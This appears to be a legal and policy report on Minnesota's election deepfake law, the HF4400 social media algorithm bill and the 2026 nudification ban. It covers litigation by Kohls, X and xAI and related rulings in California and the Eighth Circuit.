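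In the summer of 2025 the court paused X's constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal ended but let the Section 230 claim go ahead, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). That claim failed in December, when Provinzino, who was also the judge in this case, ruled that X lacked standing because nothing showed that it ever spread deepfakes with the "specific intent" of hurting a candidate or swaying an election. X's lawyer had admitted as much at the hearing. X said it mostly leaves users to correct misleading posts through comments and Community Notes, and the judge concluded that the company "is agnostic about a user's motivation," as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

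This should reassure platforms somewhat, since it suggests that merely hosting a user's deepfake is not a crime. It is not a guarantee, because Provinzino threw out the claim without deciding whether Section 230 overrides the law. X then amended its complaint. In September 2026 Ellison was asking for the dismissal of that version as well, on the ground that X still had not shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. (Musk's AI company, xAI, has a separate suit against Minnesota's 2026 ban on AI "nudification," in which a judge also cited delay when refusing an injunction, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).)

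Ellison has kept the criminal ban on election deepfakes in force largely by persuading courts that it doesn't apply to the people challenging it. Each victory also makes the law look narrower. It now seems not to cover labelled parody, and it probably doesn't cover a platform that is indifferent to what its users post.

### Rozenshtein's criticism

Alan Rozenshtein, who teaches technology law at the University of Minnesota, told the Associated Press in April 2025 that he was "almost positive" the law would be struck down. He is not an admirer of Musk, but he thought X's case was strong.

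His main objection is that the First Amendment protects false political speech, even lies. In MPR News' *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban*, he accepted that the government can act against deepfakes that are defamatory or part of a specific fraud, but said Minnesota had gone much further by criminalizing a whole category of content.

Stephenson would presumably answer, as he did in 2023, that the restrictions should be narrowly tailored to the period when a rebuttal would come too late. That does not justify punishing a deepfake released 80 days before a party convention, which the law also covers. Rozenshtein also suggested the milder alternative of requiring people who knowingly create or distribute a deepfake to disclose that it is one. The state would have to explain why such a rule would not be enough. If the courts continue to treat labelled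 deepfakes as lawful, Minnesota already has something close to a disclosure rule, though the penalty for leaving out the label is jail.

Rozenshtein also wanted the state to have evidence that deepfakes were causing real problems before it limited speech. Provinzino's order mentions cases that fit Stephenson's argument better than the New Hampshire robocall he had in mind in 2024. In Slovakia, a fake recording of a candidate claiming to have rigged the election came out a few days before the vote. In Taiwan, a group linked to the Chinese Communist Party posted a fake endorsement on election day. These cases show that people release deepfakes when there is almost no time to answer, but not that the fakes changed anyone's vote. Rozenshtein doubts that a ban would help much, because "people want to be fooled."

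His third worry was that platforms would "censor a massive amount" to avoid criminal liability. The December 2025 ruling weakens this concern, since a company that doesn't care who wins seems to face little risk. But a cautious company might still delete a doubtful video rather than argue about its own intent in front of a jury.

Rozenshtein thought the sexual deepfake provisions would be easier to defend, because the harm is clearer and the speech has little First Amendment value. Neither Kohls and Franson nor X has challenged those provisions in these suits.

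### The California rulings

Kohls did much better in California, where Newsom had condemned the Harris video and soon afterwards signed two deepfake bills. Stephenson's bill dates from the year before, so it was not modeled on them. One of the California laws, AB 2839, barred people from posting "materially deceptive" videos of candidates. Judge John Mendez blocked it in October 2024, writing that fear of digital fakes did not entitle lawmakers to "bulldoze over the longstanding tradition of critique, parody, and satire." In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Mendez (2025) gave Kohls and other humorists a final victory against the law.

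The other, AB 2655, imposed duties on large platforms. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reported that Mendez struck it down in August 2025 in a case that X had joined. He based his final judgment on Section 230. In January 2026, a federal court in Hawaii also blocked that state's election deepfake law in a suit by the satirical website The Babylon Bee.

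These rulings don't bind Minnesota courts, but they show how much the outcome in Minnesota has depended on procedure. Kohls sued California on the day Newsom signed AB 2839, so nobody could accuse him of delay. According to his rehearing petition, federal courts in California and Hawaii also accept a plaintiff's reading of a law for standing purposes as long as it is arguable. X's position was easier in California too, because AB 2655 regulated platforms directly and Minnesota's law does not mention them.

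### A warning from the Eighth Circuit

A different panel of the Eighth Circuit has since ruled against another Minnesota election law, which makes it a crime to knowingly spread materially false information within 60 days of an election, intending to stop someone from voting. That law might have covered a robocall like the fake Biden one. The Minnesota Voters Alliance, a group that campaigns on election integrity, wanted to keep arguing that people who have left prison but are still under supervision cannot vote, although a state statute allows them to.

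In August, Stras (2026) ordered a preliminary injunction in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison* protecting the Alliance and its members. The Alliance had a clearer injury than Kohls because a county had already filed a claim against it, so the court could reach the First Amendment question that the Kohls panel had avoided.

| Feature | False voting information law | Election deepfake law |
|---|---|---|
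| Knowledge required | Knows the information is materially false | Knows the item is a deepfake, or is reckless about it |
| Must anyone be deceived? | No | No |
| Who can ask a court to stop the speech | Attorney general, county attorneys, anyone injured | Attorney general, county and city attorneys, the person depicted, an injured candidate |
| Can they ask in advance? | Yes, with a "reasonable basis to believe" a violation is intended | Yes, if they reasonably believe a violation is coming |

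Stras relied on *281 Care Committee* in writing that any regulation of false political speech must pass strict scrutiny. The state had argued that speech meant to stop people voting was closer to fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect. He answered that fraud requires someone to act on the lie and be harmed by it. The deepfake law does not require this either, so the fraud argument would probably fail there too. Provinzino will have to follow this decision when she reaches the constitutional claims, unless a higher authority changes it.

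Stras then found that the law was not narrowly tailored, mainly because the state could correct false claims without prosecuting anyone. Minnesota can defend the deepfake law more easily on this point. The state knew exactly which people under supervision the Alliance might mislead and could have called or emailed them, but it has no such list of everyone who has seen a fake video. The Alliance was also taking a position in a real legal dispute, whereas nobody has a sincere opinion that a fabricated speech took place. Stras also rejected the claim that the law was too vague, observing that a few difficult cases do not make a statute unconstitutional. That should help the state defend the phrase "reasonable person."

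Other parts of the opinion are less favorable to the law's supporters. Stras objected that private opponents could use lawsuits to inflict political damage, and Harry Niska gave a similar warning during the 2023 House debate. The deepfake law lets fewer people sue, but they include candidates, who have the most to gain.

The law's provision for advance injunctions is the part most at risk in court. Stras called the equivalent provision "a prior restraint of the worst kind," because a judge could silence someone on little more than a guess about what they were going to say. He also noted that, close to an election, even a temporary order is effectively final. Stephenson's argument that a candidate may have no time to rebut a deepfake released just before the vote therefore also applies to a satirist, who may have no time to appeal a wrongful order to take down a video.

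If a court struck down that provision, the criminal ban could still stand. The legislature dropped the clause in Stephenson's 2024 bill that would have preserved the rest of the section if a court struck down part of it, but Stras pointed out that Minnesota statutes are severable unless they specify otherwise. Prosecutors could still bring charges after the fact, but candidates would lose their best chance under the law to stop a deepfake before people vote.

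## Social media algorithms, AI tools and the role of the states

In March 2024 Stephenson proposed the Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act (HF4400) to regulate how social media companies choose which posts people see and who can contact them, whereas the election deepfake law regulates what people post. He told the House Commerce Committee, which he chaired, that he wanted "some guardrails" on "an almost completely unregulated, massively important sector of our economy," according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Commerce panel OKs bill proposing to 'put some guardrails' on social media* (2024). He was particularly worried about children's mental health.

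The bill drew mostly on a February 2024 report that the legislature had ordered from Attorney General Keith Ellison (Hopkins, 2024, *Bill Summary H.F. 4400*). The report found that many users, especially young ones, faced bullying and harassment that the platforms' choices made easier. It also found that fraud and manipulation often began with unwanted contact from a stranger, which loose default privacy settings allowed.

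Stephenson repeated his concern about children in an April newsletter, *Legislative Update* (2024). The newsletter's description of the bill follows Hopkins's summary almost word for word, so Stephenson's remarks in committee are better evidence of his own thinking about it.

### What the bill required

The rules covered platforms with more than 10,000 monthly users that did business in Minnesota. The amended text of the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 4400* (2024) required a platform to let users indicate in two clicks or less whether a post was of high or low quality and whether it matched their preferences. Its algorithm then had to favour posts that matched those preferences and that a "varied set of account holders" rated highly. It could not promote unrelated posts to keep people on the site.

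Under this definition, spending time on a post, commenting on it or resharing it did not count as a preference. Someone who couldn't look away from videos of car crashes, for example, had not asked to see more of them. Ravi Iyer, a University of Southern California researcher who had spent more than four years at Meta, told the committee that users were receiving more and more disturbing, graphic and sexual content, which AI-powered algorithms often recommended.

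Under the privacy rules, only a user's connections and those people's connections could find or message the account by default. Platforms could not prompt users to loosen these settings. Iyer said people join to talk to friends and "don't realize that anyone in the world may be able to contact you."

The same list of defaults contained the bill's main rule on AI. A platform would have needed a user's explicit consent to "allow or facilitate" the use of their posts, or their facial or biometric data, in generative AI models. The rule applied to platforms, not AI developers, so a company that scraped posts despite a platform's efforts to stop it would not have broken the rule. It also would have done little about deepfakes, because many tools can make one from a single uploaded photo.

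Another provision capped how much people could post, comment, react and send messages each day. For accounts less than 30 days old, the cap was the median account's level of activity on the platform. Older accounts had a higher cap, and a platform could let them exceed it if the platform reduced the effect of the extra activity on other users. Hopkins explained that a small minority of very active accounts, often new "burner" accounts, can dominate discussion.

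Users would also have been able to turn off endless feeds, autoplay and visible like counts, and phones with parental controls would have done this automatically. Platforms would have had to publish the results of product experiments on 1,000 or more users and explain, to any user who asked, why the algorithm had promoted a particular post.

### Would it have survived in court?

Robert Singleton of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the committee that the bill was vague, would chill speech and was "destined to lose in court." He predicted that platforms would remove too much content for fear of being sued, leaving users with a "bland or unvaried online experience." Stephenson disagreed, saying that the bill was crafted differently from other states' laws that courts had struck down, according to a paraphrase by the Minnesota House of Representatives. The House account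 does not identify those laws or the differences.

Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute, which promotes free markets and limited government, compared HF4400 to a Florida social media law in *Testimony in Opposition to Minnesota HF 4400* (2024). A federal appeals court had kept the Florida law on hold, partly because it let users demand a feed without the platform's usual editorial choices. Withrow thought HF4400 was arguably worse because its restrictions applied unless the user opted out.

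The text of HF4400 partly supports Stephenson. Florida's law protected political candidates from being banned by platforms, whereas HF4400 did not favour any speaker or viewpoint and left the choice of content largely to users. The original bill, the Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act*, let private individuals sue, but the amended version left enforcement to the attorney general, which makes Singleton's fear of litigation less persuasive. Withrow also criticised the private lawsuits in his testimony, but the version Hopkins summarised that day no longer allowed them.

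However, courts have often treated a platform's arrangement of posts as its own speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided that July, the Supreme Court said that platforms express themselves when they compile feeds according to their own standards, though it left open whether this applies to algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. HF4400 would have dictated what platforms favour. Singleton's complaint about vagueness was also strongest against this bill's standard, because two companies could disagree in good faith about what a "varied set of account holders" considers "high quality."

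The daily caps might have been even harder to defend, because they limited ordinary people's speech. If most accounts on a platform post nothing on a given day, the median is zero, and a literal reading would stop new users from posting for a month, including a first-time candidate who opened an account in October. Because the caps applied regardless of subject, a court would probably have used a less demanding test than strict scrutiny, but it would still have asked whether they restricted far more speech than necessary. The caps fit poorly with Stephenson's statement a year earlier that restrictions on speech should be "narrowly tailored."

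### What became of the bill

HF4400 did not advance as a separate bill after its second reading on March 18, 2024, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024). A Senate committee set its companion aside on April 9, as FastDemocracy's *SF 4696* (2024) shows. By then Stephenson was pursuing his social media rules through a larger commerce bill. The House passed that bill 70-61, according to KFIL Radio's *Minnesota House OKs Consumer Protection Social Media Bill*. Because the bill covered many other subjects, the vote does not show how many members objected to the social media rules.

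Some of the proposal evidently became law. A later bill published by the Minnesota Legislature amends existing social media provisions that use the same defined term, "accessible user interface." The enacted version appears to contain mainly the disclosure duties, without the rules on feeds, privacy defaults and AI consent.

### Stephenson's part in the nudification ban

In 2026, Minnesota banned nudification tools, which turn an ordinary photo of someone into a realistic nude image. News reports usually credit the bill, HF1606, to Jess Hanson, a DFL representative from Burnsville, but it was originally Stephenson's. A House staff summary of February 16, 2026, still listed him as its author (Pampuch, 2026, *Bill Summary H.F. 1606*). The Minnesota Legislature's official record, *HF 1606*, shows that the bill was introduced in February 2025 and that Hanson became chief author on February 17,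 2026. Stephenson had become caucus leader five months earlier, which may explain the change. He remained a co-author (Minnesota Legislature, 2026, *H. F. No. 1606*).

His version carried a harsher civil penalty than the final law. Pampuch described it as at least $500,000 each time someone unlawfully accessed, downloaded or used a tool. The enacted text, the Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606*, made $500,000 the maximum.

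The Minnesota House of Representatives' *Journal of the House* (2026) records that Stephenson voted for the bill when the House passed it 132-1 on April 23. He and every other DFL member voted against a Republican amendment that would have required pornography websites to verify users' ages. The amendment failed on a 67-67 tie. The Minnesota House of Representatives' *Ban on nudification technology passes House by wide margin* quotes Hanson's objection that the amendment "muddies" the bill, but it does not quote Stephenson, and his vote alone doesn't establish what he thinks of age verification.

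### Punishing the toolmaker

The nudification ban addresses a gap in Stephenson's 2023 law, which applies only when someone shares a fake. Three women testified for HF1606 after a man they knew turned their photos into pornography, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Victims ask lawmakers to ban nudification technology for photos*. He had altered photos of about 80 women. One of the three, Molly Kelley, said victims had to show dissemination and "sometimes we just don't have it," according to MPR News' *Minnesota poised to become first in the nation with AI nudification ban* (2026).

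| | 2023 sexual deepfake provisions | 2026 nudification ban |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | The person who spreads the image | The owner of the tool, and anyone who advertises it |
| What triggers liability | Sharing | Access or use to create an image, or advertising |
| Must the defendant know about the lack of consent? | Yes in a civil suit; in a criminal case, it is enough that they should have known | No such requirement |
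| Penalty | Up to three years in prison and a $5,000 fine in aggravated cases; civil penalty of up to $100,000 | Civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each access, download or use |
| Can victims sue? | Yes | Yes |

The 2026 law keeps the requirement that a reasonable person would believe the intimate body part belongs to the person shown. It exempts tools that require the user to have substantial technical or artistic skill, which should protect ordinary photo-editing software.

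Drew Roach, the Republican who cast the only vote against the bill, said it would "attack a software" instead of the perpetrators. He noted, correctly, that people who know how to make the images themselves still could. Hanson replied that the state did pursue perpetrators but the law was too weak to catch many of them. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cited an estimate that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, generated about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. Prosecutors could not investigate that many users one by one, which strengthens Hanson's argument.

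### xAI's challenge

xAI sued Minnesota on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect. It called the law an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech," according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The Associated Press described the suit as a possible test of how far states can go in regulating AI (Levy and Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology*).

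A central problem is that the law may punish companies that didn't knowingly do anything wrong. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) called the law "basically strict liability," because a company could face the penalty even if the person depicted had consented or the company had tried to prevent the use. The text has no exception for either case. The state could argue that a company doesn't "allow" something it tries to block, but the word "allow" doesn't appear in a separate clause that bars a service from nudifying an image "on behalf of a user."

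The Supreme Court rejected strict liability for booksellers in *Smith v. California* (1959), reasoning that a seller who could be jailed for an obscene book they had never read would stock only books they had checked. An AI company might similarly block lawful images to avoid penalties. Minnesota could reply that its penalty is civil and that an AI company's software makes the image, whereas a bookseller sells someone else's work.

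Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on September 4. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). Five days later he refused to suspend it during xAI's appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*).

The Eighth Circuit then blocked the law on October 2 while it considers the appeal, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons. Courts usually grant such an injunction only when they see some prospect of success, so the order is a bad sign for Minnesota, but it isn't a ruling that the law is unconstitutional. The appeal was still under way on November 4, when the legal scholar Jeff Kosseff wrote in *Musk's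 Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (2026) that it might settle what state of mind makes an AI company liable.

Ellison's office argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that state legislatures are "not powerless to stop the tools." That is the attorney general's argument, not Stephenson's. The Minnesota House of Representatives' press release responding to the lawsuit, *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk's challenge of Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), likewise gives Hanson's views.

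### Federal law and the 2027 session

Congress could make much of this moot by preempting (overriding) state AI laws. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Government Technology's *State AI Regulation Ban Faces Bipartisan Resistance in Minnesota* quoted two state senators but not Stephenson. Erin Maye Quade said the federal government should ideally take the lead but complained that the budget bill contained no guardrails. Eric Lucero, a Republican, defended states' rights but had some sympathy for a moratorium.

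Stephenson's bills suggest that he doesn't think states need to wait for Congress. In his 2024 newsletter, he also promoted his bill on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all legal content equally. But he could support state rules while Congress does nothing and still accept a national standard later. He does not say in the newsletter whether Congress should be able to override state laws.

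At the start of the 2026 session, Stephenson listed his priorities in another *Legislative Update* (2026) as the cost of living, the response to federal immigration enforcement, gun violence and fraud. He did not include AI. After he became Speaker-designate, CBS News' *Incoming Minnesota House Speaker Zack Stephenson vows to revive semi-automatic weapons ban* (2026) reported that gun bills would come at the beginning of the 2027 session.

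The Minnesota House of Representatives announced on November 19 that the new House will have a committee on emerging technology, including AI and social media regulation. Dozens of AI bills failed to pass on their own in 2025, according to MPR News' *Artificial intelligence and legislation* (2025). The House was evenly split that year, and the DFL majority will make such bills easier to pass in 2027. In the statement accompanying the committee announcement, Stephenson praised the committee chairs' talent and diversity but did not mention AI.
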